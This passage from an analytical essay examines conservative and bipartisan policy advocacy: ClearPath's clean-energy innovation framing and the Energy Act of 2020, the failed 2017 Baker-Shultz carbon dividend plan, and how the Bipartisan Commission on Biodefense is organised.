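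The sponsors have continued to defend their law. Durbin, Booker, Grassley and Lee filed a joint brief in September 2024 on behalf of a prisoner seeking resentencing under the act, according to The Washington Times (2024). In August 2026, Booker's office announced another brief, which only the two Democrats filed (Office of Senator Cory Booker, *Booker, Durbin Submit Amicus Brief to Supreme Court in Maxwell v. Dinis*). This is weak evidence of a split, since the Republicans may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to their view of the law.

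That case concerns William Maxwell, who is serving 20 years for racketeering and first petitioned the Supreme Court without a lawyer. The Court will decide whether prisoners can dispute their time credits through habeas corpus, the traditional way to challenge unlawful detention. The government had urged the Court not to take the case. In June the Court appointed a private lawyer to defend the lower court's ruling against Maxwell, as it usually does when the government will not defend a ruling. If Maxwell loses, prisoners will have fewer ways to enforce the credits, and the credits' value will depend more on how each administration runs the Bureau of Prisons.

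## ClearPath and the case for clean energy as innovation

Dagan and Teles expected the method that worked on prisons to fail on the environment, because energy companies have such a firm place in the Republican Party. ClearPath, a conservative clean-energy group in Washington, has tried to avoid conflict with energy companies by asking for policies many of them can accept. It wants the government to help develop advanced nuclear reactors, carbon capture (trapping carbon dioxide from a power plant or factory before it reaches the air) and similar technologies, and it does not campaign for limits on emissions. This approach, called innovation framing, presents clean energy as a matter of technology, cost and national strength.

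### Faison's three organisations

Jay Faison, a Republican from Charlotte, North Carolina, funded ClearPath with money from the sale of his audio-visual equipment company. ClearPath dates its founding to 2014, but Faison announced his gift in June 2015. He gave $165 million to a foundation and $10 million to a related political nonprofit, as Gardner (2015) reported in *Republican Pours Money Into U.S. Climate*. At the time, he wanted to explain climate science and the business opportunities in solar power to centrist Republicans.

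The message soon changed. By July 2016, when Faison spoke to E&E News, ClearPath was promoting nuclear power, hydropower and natural gas, and its website described clean energy as "more than windmills and solar panels". Faison said that members of the Republican Policy Committee had "basically recited our platform" at a recent meeting. Republicans could adopt this platform without conceding that their party had been wrong about the science.

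The foundation is a charity, so it can brief legislators but has to stay out of elections. The political nonprofit can lobby freely and run issue advertisements. The third organisation, a super PAC, can spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with the candidates it helps.

The charity began mainly as a funder. In its first year it spent $800,000 on salaries and more than $8 million on grants, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Filling a Void on the Right* (2020). By 2017 salaries had risen to $2.7 million and grants had fallen to about $4.8 million. In 2020 it had 15 staff doing their own analysis, polling and advocacy.

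### One policy, two arguments

Carbon capture shows how the framing works. A federal tax credit, known as 45Q after its section of the tax code, pays companies for each ton of carbon dioxide they capture and bury or use. The government also helps pay for demonstration plants.

The emissions argument for this policy is that some of the factories and power plants that release carbon dioxide will be hard to replace, so the country needs equipment to clean them up. House Science Committee Democrats made this argument in their fact sheet *House Science, Space, and Technology Committee legislation in the Energy Act*, which tied research on carbon capture and other technologies to the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius. On this view, the policy succeeds if emissions fall far enough, and if they don't, the obvious next step is to require companies to cut them.

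Richard Powell, then ClearPath's executive director, made the other argument to a House subcommittee. In *Testimony of Richard J. Powell*, Powell (2021) noted that more than ten million Americans worked in manufacturing and heavy industry. He argued that if the government forced factories to cut emissions before they could do so cheaply, some production would move to countries with weaker environmental standards. America would lose the jobs, and global emissions might rise. Affordable carbon capture equipment would let the factories stay, and American companies could sell it to fast-growing countries such as Indonesia and Nigeria. Powell wanted federal export agencies to finance those sales, partly to compete with China.

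Faison had used China in a similar way in his 2019 *Testimony before the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee*. He said that China still planned to add about as much coal capacity as the entire American coal fleet had. In his view, the United States could either bet that China and India would close their new plants at the expense of growth, or develop cleaner technology and sell it to them.

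Powell and Faison were open about the environmental aim. Powell called climate change "an urgent challenge", and Faison described the deaths and damage from California's wildfires. Powell also cited an estimate that a permanent tax credit would make it economical to capture about a tenth of American industrial emissions. But they also gave legislators who cared little about emissions other reasons to vote for the credit. This framing affects how supporters respond if the policy falls short, because someone who backed carbon capture for jobs and exports can call for more research and never consider a limit on emissions.

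### Elections, courses and jobs

ClearPath rewarded Republicans who took up its issues. Faison launched its super PAC in February 2016 and pledged $5 million. The super PAC's strategists had run the national campaign organisations for Republican governors and House candidates, according to a press release from ClearPath Action. It endorsed Senators Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte and several House members. Faison told E&E News that he wanted to move only 0.5 to 2 per cent of voters in important races and would test every message against a control group. Portman won easily and Ayotte lost by about a thousand votes, but the results alone can't show whether the advertisements helped either candidate.

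The charity's main course for congressional staff is the Clean Energy Innovation Academy. In 2020 it held seven briefings with industry and university experts on subjects such as nuclear power, energy storage and carbon capture. ClearPath certified the 13 people who completed at least four of them. The academy later added site visits. In August 2024, eight Senate staff toured a nuclear plant, two national laboratory sites and a fusion company in Washington State (Sollazzo and Carpenter, 2024). They worked for members of the committees that handle energy, the environment, taxes and spending. Some were communications staff, who would have to explain a vote to the public. That October another group visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee (Wetherbee and Houghtalen, 2024).

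These numbers are small, but a few well-placed aides can greatly affect a bill. The organizers also choose what the aides see. An aide who has visited a reactor's control room and met its engineers may well come home more enthusiastic about nuclear power, and nobody on the trip is assigned to argue against it.

ClearPath also places its own recruits in Congress. In March 2024 it launched a leadership programme to fill what ClearPath (2024) called a "significant talent gap" among conservative staff. By its own count, five current and former fellows were then working on Capitol Hill. The programme's director, Dana Faught, had spent more than 15 years recruiting students for The Fund for American Studies. Steiner and Faught (2024) promised congressional offices candidates who held conservative values, cared about climate policy and had already passed ClearPath's vetting. An office that accepts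 a fellow for a year gets an energy specialist without checking whether the person fits the party.

Some fellows have stayed in the field. Ashley Higgins was a senior energy policy adviser in the Senate by the time of the 2024 trip, and Mallory Shaevsky moved from Capitol Hill to ClearPath's government affairs team. ClearPath publishes testimonials from these and other former fellows but does not say how many left energy policy, so the programme's success rate is unclear.

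Citizens for Responsible Energy Solutions (CRES), another conservative group, also concentrates on Republicans in Congress and uses much the same language as ClearPath. In its statement on the Energy Act of 2020, CRES praised Republicans for "thoughtful, free-market solutions" and contrasted these with government mandates. The American Conservation Coalition organises young conservatives outside Congress. A legislator may need both kinds of help, since a well-drafted bill is easier to support when some of the party's own voters are asking for it.

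### The Energy Act of 2020

The best evidence of ClearPath's influence is the Energy Act of 2020, which President Trump signed that December as part of a pandemic relief and government spending package. Lisa Murkowski, the Alaska Republican who chaired the Senate energy committee, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia, its senior Democrat, led the work with two House committees. Nearly 70 senators had sponsored or cosponsored some part of the act, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Energy Act of 2020*. The act drew on 37 Senate bills, 29 of them bipartisan.

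The act authorised $35 billion over five years, Bloomberg Law's *Largest in Decade Energy Innovation Plan Gets Into Spending Bill* (2020) reported. An authorisation sets up programmes and recommends how much to spend on them, but Congress must still provide the money in separate spending bills. Thomas (2021), in *Congress Sets New Goals for DOE Technology Programs*, compared the recommended sums with what the Energy Department was receiving:

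| Programme | Annual funding at the time | Annual funding the act recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture, use and storage | About $200 million | More than $1 billion |
| Advanced reactor demonstrations | $250 million | $405 million |
| Fusion research | $672 million | More than $900 million |
| ARPA-E, which funds risky energy research | $427 million | $761 million by 2025 |
| Renewable energy | $646 million | $782 million |

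Funding for carbon capture would rise roughly fivefold, and funding for renewable energy would rise by about a fifth. The act also called for six carbon-capture demonstrations by the end of fiscal year 2025, at two coal plants, two gas plants and two industrial sites.

Thomas gives an example of how little an authorisation guarantees. The act recommended raising funding to $584 million by 2025 for the construction of a reactor to test new fuels and materials. In the same package, the legislators who control spending cut that year's budget for the reactor from $65 million to $45 million.

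Each party described the law in its own terms. Democrats on the House Science Committee called it "a down payment on fighting climate change". The committee's Republicans, in *A Smart Clean Energy Package*, presented it as a defeat for a "Green New Deal wish list" and stressed innovation, lower spending than Democrats had proposed and less reliance on China for minerals. This is close to what Dagan and Teles meant by trans-partisanship, although the negotiators also made ordinary compromises over money.

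The strongest link between ClearPath and the act is Spencer Nelson. He worked at ClearPath for four years, mainly on nuclear energy and innovation, and joined Murkowski's committee staff in 2019. When he returned, ClearPath (2021) described him as "largely the pen and lead negotiator" for the committee's majority. The Breakthrough Institute's biography page, *Spencer Nelson*, also calls him a lead architect of the act, but it lists him as ClearPath staff, so that description may have come from ClearPath too.

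In March 2020 ClearPath also joined the Chamber of Commerce and nearly 40 other organisations in a coalition backing the Senate bill, according to a newsletter from ClearPath Action. The Senate had just voted 90 to 4 to open debate. Such broad support makes it hard to argue that the bill depended on any single group. Thomas's detailed account credits Murkowski and Manchin and does not mention ClearPath, though reporters seldom name the staff who draft a law. Nelson's career is good evidence that ClearPath supplied expertise that a Republican chairman wanted, but not that the act would have failed or looked much different without him.

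### The argument over emission limits

David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worked with ClearPath on research funding and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the cooperation had been effective. But he considered research only a building block, and argued that climate change would continue until governments set declining limits on carbon emissions.

Powell answered that government was often the obstacle to new clean energy. He testified that federal permits could take five to ten years and warned that requiring deeper cuts before the technology was ready would endanger reliable power and jobs. He also asked for "politically realistic" policies. A smaller programme that both parties supported might do more good than a limit that the next Congress would repeal.

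They mainly disagree about whether a cleaner technology will spread once it works. Faison's favourite example was shale gas, which federal research and a tax credit helped make cheap enough to displace coal. Carbon capture is different because it adds equipment to a plant without making its electricity more valuable. The Petra Nova project in Texas received a $190 million federal grant and started capturing carbon from a coal plant in 2016. Its operator shut it down in 2020 because it no longer made economic sense, although it reopened three years later. Without a limit on emissions or a large enough subsidy, a company has little reason to keep running such equipment.

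The package containing the Energy Act also included a limit on emissions. It ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases found in refrigerators and air conditioners, by 85 per cent over about 15 years. The Washington Examiner's *Congress set to pass the ‘biggest action ever taken’* (2020) cites an estimate that this would prevent emissions equal to 900 million metric tons of carbon dioxide. John Barrasso, a Republican senator who helped negotiate the limit, described it as protecting the environment "through innovation".

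Republicans could accept this mandate partly because manufacturers were already switching to other chemicals. That supports Powell's view that technology should come first. But it also supports Doniger, because Congress did not rely on the new chemicals to spread by themselves.

Experiments give only modest support to the idea that framing changes minds. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay asked people whether they accepted a scientific forecast of warming. Among Republicans, 22 per cent accepted the forecast after reading about regulation as the remedy, compared with 55 per cent after reading about free-market remedies such as green technology. This suggests that some people reject the science because they dislike the usual policies. But the experiment measured beliefs just after people had read a short text, and a legislator also has to worry about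 donors and primary voters. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found in 2016 that justifying climate policy by its economic or health benefits did not make Americans more likely to support it.

### What survived in 2025

The budget law that Trump signed in July 2025 was a harder test. It rewrote the clean-energy tax credits that Democrats had passed in 2022 without any Republican votes. Wind and solar projects lost the credits unless developers started building within a year or finished by the end of 2027. New nuclear, geothermal and battery projects can still get the full credit if construction starts by the end of 2033, though with restrictions on Chinese suppliers. The law also kept the carbon capture credit, but ended the credit for electric car buyers that September.

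The technologies that kept their support were mostly ones that ClearPath had promoted for years. This fits the claim that Republicans will protect clean energy that they regard as their own. But oil companies wanted the carbon-capture credit and utilities wanted nuclear power, so these technologies had powerful defenders anyway. Carbon capture also lost some support in May 2025, when the Energy Department cancelled 24 awards worth $3.7 billion, many of them for carbon capture and cleaner factories.

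The arguments about reliability and national strength can also favour fossil fuels. Alex Fitzsimmons, a former senior director at ClearPath, was acting under secretary of energy when he discussed the administration's policy on Columbia Energy Exchange's *Alex Fitzsimmons on the DOE’s ‘Energy Dominance’ Agenda*. The host asked why the country should not use every source of power while demand was rising so fast. Fitzsimmons saw some role for solar and batteries but put more value on power that is available at peak demand. He said that gas, coal and nuclear plants had supplied 85 per cent of the electricity in the regions affected by a recent winter storm. The department had meanwhile issued emergency orders to keep coal plants open. Powell had used the Texas blackouts of 2021 to argue for a wider range of clean sources, and had noted that most of the capacity lost there ran on gas or coal.

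Fitzsimmons became associate deputy secretary in May 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Announces Leadership Changes*. ClearPath can't take much credit for his rise, because he had been a deputy assistant secretary in the department before he joined the group (ClearPath, 2020).

ClearPath has also changed its language. Its Conservative Climate Leadership Program of 2024 had been renamed the ClearPath Conservative Leadership Program by October 2025, when White (2025) described a fellows' trip to a national laboratory near Chicago. The group still lists lower global emissions among its aims. Furqueron (2026) reports that at its training day in July 2026, young staff heard from Interior and Energy department officials and attended a session on data centres and their power demand.

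## The carbon dividend plan of 2017 and the limits of elder statesmen

ClearPath spared Republicans from voting for a price on carbon emissions. In *The Conservative Case for Carbon Dividends*, published in February 2017, a group of much better-known Republicans asked them to support one. James Baker and George Shultz, who had each served as both secretary of state and secretary of the Treasury, led the eight-person group that wrote it. A carbon dividend is a fee on carbon emissions whose revenue the government returns to residents in equal payments.

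Their co-authors included Henry Paulson, who ran the Treasury under George W. Bush, and the economists Martin Feldstein and Gregory Mankiw, who had chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Reagan and Bush respectively. The Climate Leadership Council's *Our History* also lists Rob Walton, a former chairman of Walmart, the venture capitalist Thomas Stephenson, and Ted Halstead, the founder of New America. Halstead set up the council to promote the plan. None of the eight then held public office, and Shultz was 96.

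### A fee, a cheque and a trade

The fee would start at $40 per ton of carbon dioxide and rise over time. A border adjustment would charge imports from countries without a similar fee and refund American exporters, so factories would have less reason to move abroad. In return, the government would scrap many of its climate regulations, including President Obama's limits on emissions from power plants.

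To make the plan acceptable to people who doubted the science, Shultz and Baker (2017) called it an insurance policy in *A Conservative Answer to Climate Change*, since people buy insurance without being sure they will need it. Republicans wrote the plan, but Resources for the Future's *Baker-Shultz Carbon Tax Proposal Informed by RFF Research* says that it drew on the institute's analysis of the American Opportunity Carbon Fee Act, a bill by the Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse.

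Under the plan, a family of four was supposed to receive about $2,000 in the first year. That figure can be checked against a Treasury staff paper, *Methodology for Analyzing a Carbon Tax* (Horowitz, Cronin and colleagues, 2017). According to the text in Tax Notes' *Treasury OTA Report Says Carbon Tax Would Allow for 'Tax Swap'*, a fee of $49 a ton would raise a net $194 billion in 2019, or $583 per person. Dividing the revenue by the fee gives 3.96 billion tons, and dividing it by the payment per person gives about 333 million people. The last column applies the plan's fee to the same number of tons and people.

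| First year | Treasury's example | The 2017 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per ton | $49 | $40 |
| Tons, in effect | 3.96 billion | 3.96 billion |
| Net revenue | $194 billion | $158 billion |
| Payment per person | $583 | $476 |
| Payment to a family of four | $2,332 | $1,904 |

The result is about 5 per cent below the authors' figure, which is close enough for a round number. It assumes that children receive full shares and that emissions would be the same under either fee, although they would be slightly higher under the lower one. The 3.96 billion tons in the table is less than the country emits. It is the amount that would produce Treasury's net figure, which allows for the fact that a carbon fee reduces what other taxes bring in. A government that paid out everything it collected could send bigger cheques, but it would have to make up the lost taxes some other way.

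A family's net gain is its cheque minus the extra it pays for fuel and goods. According to the Institute for Energy Research, which opposes carbon taxes, the Treasury tables show that the richest tenth of families would pay an average of $4,111 more a year under the $49 fee. A family of four paying that much more would get back little more than half of it. Families that used much less energy could come out ahead.

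### Cover for serving Republicans

The elder statesmen behind the plan hoped that their names would make the idea safe for Republicans who still had to win elections. In *A Conservative Plan to Combat Global Warming*, Feldstein (2017) wrote that he was listing his colleagues "to emphasize the level of conservative support". A senator under attack for supporting a carbon fee could answer that Reagan's secretary of state had proposed it. Edwin Meese had provided the same kind of identity vouching on prisons.

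Citizens' Climate Lobby, a grassroots group that also wants a carbon fee and dividend, contrasts this strategy with its own in *The Climate Leadership Council's Carbon Dividends Plan*. The council concentrated on winning Republicans through prominent leaders and large companies, while the lobby tries to show members of Congress that their constituents support the policy.

The prominence of its backers did get the plan a hearing. On 8 February, the day they unveiled it, Baker and others spent 45 minutes in the White House with the president's economic adviser Gary Cohn, chief of staff Reince Priebus and aide Kellyanne Conway, according to *Prominent Republicans Pitch Carbon-Tax Plan to Top Trump Aides* (Dlouhy and Talev, 2017).

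Baker admitted beforehand that the group faced an uphill slog. Within hours of the announcement, Grover Norquist, whose endorsement had helped make prison reform respectable, attacked the plan on Twitter. Fox Business' *Carbon tax push from former GOP officials faces uphill slog* quotes him as saying that "the Left offers to trade those regs for a carbon tax". Norquist had attributed a plan by two of Reagan's cabinet secretaries to the Left, and conservatives who cared about taxes were used to trusting his judgment.

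Congressional leaders quickly rejected a carbon tax. By 19 February, a spokesman for House Speaker Paul Ryan had ruled one out, as had the committee that writes tax law, The Washington Times (2017) reported. In March, a spokesman for Senate Majority Leader Mitch McConnell repeated that he had "long been an opponent of an energy tax", according to Axios (2017). The same day, the president's press secretary declined to rule out the idea, but an official ruled it out within hours. The White House had to rule it out again in April, Washington Examiner's *White House shoots down carbon and value-added taxes* (2017) reported.

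### More endorsements

The council responded by collecting more endorsements. ExxonMobil, BP, ConocoPhillips, Ford, General Motors, Microsoft and PepsiCo were among its founding corporate members. In 2018 Exelon, First Solar and the wind industry's trade association paid for a separate lobbying group, Americans for Carbon Dividends. It hired Trent Lott, a former Republican leader of the Senate who had left in 2007. Halstead (2019), in *Testimony of Ted Halstead*, told a House committee that the council had built the broadest coalition in American history for a national climate policy.

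The most prominent endorsement was the *Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends* (2019), published in The Wall Street Journal. It called for a rising carbon tax that would replace regulations and fund equal rebates. The first signatories included 27 Nobel laureates and all four living former chairs of the Federal Reserve, and more than 3,500 other economists later signed, according to Harnish (2019), in *Taxing Away the Problem*. Advisers to presidents of both parties also signed.

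Kaufman (2019), in *Leading Economists Offer 5 Carbon Tax Recommendations*, judged that only three and a half of the statement's five recommendations were basic principles of economics. Economists can show that a carbon price is a cheap way to cut emissions, but whether to pay out the revenue in equal cheques is a choice about who should gain, and Nobel laureates have no special authority on that question.

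One of the signatories, Janet Yellen, became Treasury secretary two years later. The climate law that Democrats passed in 2022, while she was in office, relied on tax credits instead of a general carbon tax, so even the party friendlier to climate action did not follow the economists' advice.

### The House vote of July 2018

In July 2018, the American Energy Alliance, the Heartland Institute and 18 other conservative groups asked House Speaker Paul Ryan for a vote that would put members on record before the November elections. Inside Climate News' *House Votes to Denounce Carbon Taxes. Where Was the Climate Solutions Caucus?* (2018) reports that on 19 July the House passed a non-binding resolution declaring that a carbon tax would harm the economy. Steve Scalise, the third-ranking House Republican, sponsored it.

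The vote was 229 to 180, with two members voting present. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *House Votes for Scalise Resolution Opposing Carbon Taxes* reports that 222 Republicans and seven Democrats voted for the resolution, and six Republicans and 174 Democrats voted against it. Of the 43 Republicans in the Climate Solutions Caucus, a bipartisan group formed to look for climate policies both parties could accept, only four voted no.

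Supporters of a carbon fee saw progress, because an identical resolution had passed by 237 to 163 in 2016 with no Republicans opposed. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Resolution vote shows Republican shift on carbon taxes* stressed that the margin had shrunk from 74 votes to 49. But most of the 17 additional no votes came from Democrats, and only six from Republicans. One of the six, Ileana Ros-Lehtinen of Florida, told Matthews (2018), in *6 Republicans join Dems in opposing carbon tax resolution*, that her view of carbon taxes had changed after she joined the caucus. She was not ready to support one but did not want to "shut the door totally".

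### Why the names did not persuade

One explanation is that the authors belonged to a wing of the Republican Party that had just lost control of it to Donald Trump. Paulson had publicly said he would vote for Hillary Clinton in 2016, so he was poorly placed to convince Trump's supporters that the plan was conservative. Opponents took advantage of this. In *GOP Beltway Veterans Pitch Trump on Carbon Tax*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called the group "gray eminences".

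Age and retirement can't be the whole problem, though. Meese had been out of government for 22 years when he endorsed Right on Crime. McConnell opposed the tax even though he respected Shultz. On its page *A Climate Plan That Puts America First*, YCCD Action, a young conservatives' group that supported the plan, quotes him calling Shultz "one of the greatest Americans of our time".

Organised opposition explains more. Norquist, the Koch-backed group Americans for Prosperity and the American Energy Alliance all opposed the plan, and party leaders agreed with them. Steve Valk of Citizens' Climate Lobby told Inside Climate News that voting against the Scalise resolution would hurt a member's standing with the people who hand out committee seats. After the vote, the American Energy Alliance's *AEA Comments on Crucial House Vote Condemning a Carbon Tax* warned that members who failed to protect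 taxpayers deserved to hear from their constituents. Baker and Shultz could not offer members committee seats or protection in a primary.

Some of the largest oil companies had endorsed the plan, so it is too simple to say that the industry killed it. But their support may have been shallow. A company can sign an advertisement for a carbon fee without spending much to get one passed, and it loses little if Congress never acts.

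The plan would also have raised the price of petrol, which voters buy every week. The Competitive Enterprise Institute pointed out that $40 a ton would add 36 cents to a gallon. That figure is correct, since burning a gallon releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Drivers would see the increase at every fill-up but would have to trust Congress to keep sending the cheques.

A bill by Carlos Curbelo, a Florida Republican, is a rough test of how much the petrol price mattered. As Matthews described it before its release, the bill would charge $23 a ton and abolish the federal petrol tax. The charge would add about 20 cents a gallon and the repeal would remove 18.4, so drivers would hardly notice. Matthews still expected little support from Republican leaders. This suggests that the petrol price alone was probably not decisive, although the bill would also have made electricity cost more.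 The word "tax" may have been enough to make many Republicans oppose it.

Polling doesn't settle the question. Citizens' Climate Lobby cited a survey in which 56 per cent of Republican voters supported a carbon tax, but people support a tax more readily in a survey than after an opponent has advertised what it costs. *The Problem with a Trump Carbon Tax*, a criticism from the left in the magazine *In These Times*, argued that the plan's supporters had mistaken the approval of economists and Washington insiders for public enthusiasm. The council spent the next two years recruiting economists and companies, which did little to correct that.

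### What became of the border adjustment

Defenders of the plan can point out that one part of it, a charge on imports, gained support among serving Republicans. Senators Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and Lindsey Graham of South Carolina sponsored the Foreign Pollution Fee Act. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trade Tools for Climate Action* explains that the bill would charge certain imports based on the average pollution their country of origin emits in making them. The Climate Leadership Council welcomed the bill as a chance to build toward a larger breakthrough. It has also praised the Clean Competition Act, which Whitehouse and other Democrats introduced.

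But the 2017 plan used the border charge to protect American companies that were paying a fee at home. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Policy Design Issues for Border Carbon Adjustments* (2026) notes that the American proposals would take the place of an economy-wide carbon price and have partly geopolitical aims. Cassidy presented his bill as protecting American manufacturers from China. Republicans found the idea easier to sponsor when foreigners would pay, which is more evidence that the cost at home was a large part of the problem.

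The plan's influence on these bills is also hard to separate from other causes. The climate bill that the House passed in 2009 already included a charge on some imports. *Part of Lindsey Graham's legacy* (Cama, 2026) reports that Graham worked on climate legislation that same year, long before Baker's proposal. The European Union's border charge, in full effect since January 2026, gives American exporters a practical reason to care about border charges, whatever they thought of the plan.

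Cassidy told Siegel (2026), in *Q&A*, "I've moved the Overton window", meaning the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without embarrassment. By then he had lost his primary to a challenger backed by Trump, whom Cassidy had voted to convict in the 2021 impeachment trial. Graham died the following month, so the import fee has lost one of its two best-known Republican sponsors and will soon lose the other, Cassidy.

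The Climate Leadership Council has moved in the same direction as these bills. It opened a centre on climate and trade in 2022. Greg Bertelsen, its chief executive since 2020, previously worked on energy policy for the National Association of Manufacturers. The council's *Focus Areas* lists carbon dividends last of six, after subjects such as trade and supply chains. Its *Theory of Change* refers to "predictable market incentives" but does not mention a carbon fee. Its 2026 publications include briefings on critical minerals and proposals for reforming the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports. Much of this would also fit ClearPath's agenda.

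### Famous names without a sponsor

Prestige got the plan a White House meeting on its first day, coverage in the national press and the signatures of thousands of economists. Outsiders can give these things, or officials can grant them at little risk to themselves. To go further, the plan needed someone in government to keep arguing for it after Baker left, which was risky. Cohn reportedly earned the nickname "Carbon Tax Cohn" in the West Wing just for listening.

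The prison reformers had Jerry Madden for this step, and the Energy Act had Lisa Murkowski and Spencer Nelson, who was on her committee staff. No serving Republican helped write the 2017 plan. Its best-known young supporters were students, including members of the 22 college Republican groups that formed Students for Carbon Dividends in 2018. Some of them may have gone on to useful careers in Congress, but in July 2018 they could not vote in the House or draft its bills.

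## How the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is built

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense began in 2014 as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, co-chaired by Joe Lieberman, a former senator from Connecticut, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security. Like the group behind the carbon dividend plan, it consists of well-known people who have left office. But within seven months of its first report, a Senate committee had passed a bill based on one of its main proposals.

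### A commission without a mandate

The organisers introduced the panel to possible donors at a breakfast in Washington in November 2014. Their invitation, *Breakfast Meeting at the Army Navy Club* (2014), said nobody had comprehensively studied the government's scattered biodefense programmes in the ten years since the 9/11 Commission's report. The panel first met on 4 December. Ebola had reached the United States that autumn, and the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2014) cited the government's inadequate response as a reason for urgency. Ridge said he did not want to wait for "a biological 9/11".

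Comparing the biodefense panel to the 9/11 Commission is misleading because Congress created that commission by law and gave it subpoena power, and the president and congressional leaders chose its members. The biodefense panel set its own task. "We provided this charge to ourselves", its members wrote in their first report, *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015). They could not compel anyone to testify, worked only from unclassified material and lacked the money for site visits. Agencies do not have to respond to their recommendations.

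But a private commission doesn't have to close on a date set by law. When Ridge presented the Blueprint to senators, he told them that four commissions had examined biodefense since 2001, that not much had changed, and that "We're looking for bipartisan champions", according to CIDRAP's *Panel report recommends blueprint for fixing biodefense gaps* (2015). The 9/11 Commission shut down a month after its report, but the biodefense panel stayed to press for its recommendations, took its present name and had published 14 reports by May 2024.

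### Co-chairs and commissioners

The two co-chairs are meant to give members of each party a familiar person to trust. Neither of the first two, Lieberman and Ridge, was a typical partisan. Lieberman was the Democratic candidate for vice president in 2000, but he endorsed a Republican for president in 2008 and left the Senate as an independent. Ridge had been a moderate Republican governor of Pennsylvania. In Dagan and Teles's terms, this was bipartisanship, led by people near the centre. Lieberman died in March 2024, and the present co-chairs are Ridge and Donna Shalala, a Democrat who was President Clinton's health secretary and later served in Congress.

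The commissioners have all held high office, which gets them meetings and hearings. They also know from experience how quickly the White House loses interest in biodefense. According to the Blueprint, the first White House official to work formally on the subject was someone Shalala lent from her department in 1998. That position disappeared after the 2000 election. Ridge created a biodefense office in the White House in 2002, and President Obama eliminated it when he reorganised the staff. The Blueprint's first recommendation was therefore to put the vice president permanently in charge of biodefense. The commissioners admitted that, as former leaders, "we share responsibility for its shortcomings".

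The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Promote the Antidote* (2026) lists ten commissioners. Four won office as Republicans and three as Democrats. Two others, Margaret Hamburg and Raj Panjabi, served under Democratic presidents, and Kenneth Wainstein has served under presidents of both parties.

The commission appoints its own members. When Panjabi joined in 2023, the executive director, Asha George, announced it on behalf of the co-chairs, which suggests that the co-chairs make the final decision. The announcement, *Former Head of White House Global Health Security and Biodefense Dr. Raj* (2023), mentions no selection rule or fixed term. Appointing members internally makes it easy to add useful people, but it also means that no current party leader has vouched for any of them, as leaders do when they appoint members of a commission created by Congress.

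Several commissioners had used the panel's work while they were in Congress. In January 2016 Susan Brooks, an Indiana Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, cited it in a letter asking colleagues to support a bill on public-health emergencies. In March Fred Upton, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, cited it in an article about the Zika virus. The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2016) listed both citations among its successes. All three became commissioners after leaving Congress and brought recent knowledge of the committees the commission needs to persuade.

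### Experts and staff

The commission's ex officio members are experts who advise alongside the commissioners, although the term usually means someone who holds a seat because of another job. The first seven included Yonah Alexander, a scholar of terrorism; George Poste, a scientist who had run research at a drug company; and Lewis Libby, Vice President Cheney's former chief of staff. They gave the former politicians technical advice and sometimes appeared beside them in public. Gerald Parker, a veterinarian at Texas A&M University, testified with Wainstein to a House Armed Services subcommittee in February 2016.

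The number of ex officio members has fallen sharply since 2024, while the number of commissioners has grown:

| Report | Commissioners | Ex officio members | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 6 | 7 | 4, including an intern |
| March 2021 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| May 2024 | 8, including Lieberman | 8 | 5 |
| May 2026 | 10 | 3 | 4 |

One of the experts who left, Panjabi, was promoted to commissioner. Even so, the commission had more experts than commissioners in 2015 and now has more than three commissioners for each expert. It can still call on outside witnesses, but fewer specialists advise it continuously.

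The biotechnology industry has had a representative among the commissioners from the start. Jim Greenwood, a former Republican congressman, then led its trade association, BIO (2014), which welcomed the panel's creation. The Blueprint later recommended more reliable funding and simpler contracts for companies that develop vaccines and drugs against biological threats. This is reasonable because an anthrax drug, for example, has hardly any buyers besides the government. But Greenwood's role gives readers who distrust the industry a reason to discount the advice.

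The small staff does most of the continuous work. George has led it since Lieberman and Ridge's time. She is a former Army intelligence officer who also directed the staff of a House homeland security subcommittee, according to the Atlantic Council (2025), the think tank that now hosts the commission. Her Capitol Hill experience helps explain the form of the commission's reports.

### From testimony to a hearing

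The first study used four day-long public meetings on threat awareness, prevention, detection and response. Speakers included Republican Senator Richard Burr, Democratic Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and officials from the Obama administration. Four outside groups held workshops and reported back. Staff then arranged the speakers' findings in a table by the capabilities that a 2004 presidential directive required, and checked the findings through interviews and further research.

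This method works well for finding problems that practitioners already recognise, but less well for deciding which matter most, because the answer depends on who was invited. The panel used no statistical methods, and its witnesses included vaccine makers and others who stood to gain from larger budgets.

The Blueprint turned the testimony into 33 recommendations and 87 smaller action items. Most name the official who should act, and each has a deadline of one, three or five years. An appendix proposes congressional hearings and lists questions to ask and committees that could hold them, so an aide who knows little about biodefense could use it to start preparing a hearing.

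The commission still works this way. In the first recommendation of its 2026 report on toxins, it names the law that Congress should amend, tells the director of the CIA to produce an intelligence estimate and lists ten committees that should receive the findings. In the same report, it asks the health secretary to restore a food-safety division to at least its 2024 staffing levels, which criticises recent cuts without naming the administration that made them.

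Commissioners from different parties have presented the recommendations together. In February 2016 Shalala, who had been Clinton's health secretary, told a House subcommittee in her *Statement for the Record* that she was pleased to appear with Greenwood, a Republican former House member. Subcommittee members from either party could raise their doubts with a commissioner from their own party.

### In and out of government

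Lisa Monaco, President Obama's former homeland security adviser, joined the panel after leaving the White House. She had left the panel by the time of its March 2021 report and became deputy attorney general the following month. Wainstein, who had held the same White House job under George W. Bush, was one of the panel's six original members. He left to become the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence chief under President Biden and has since returned as a commissioner.

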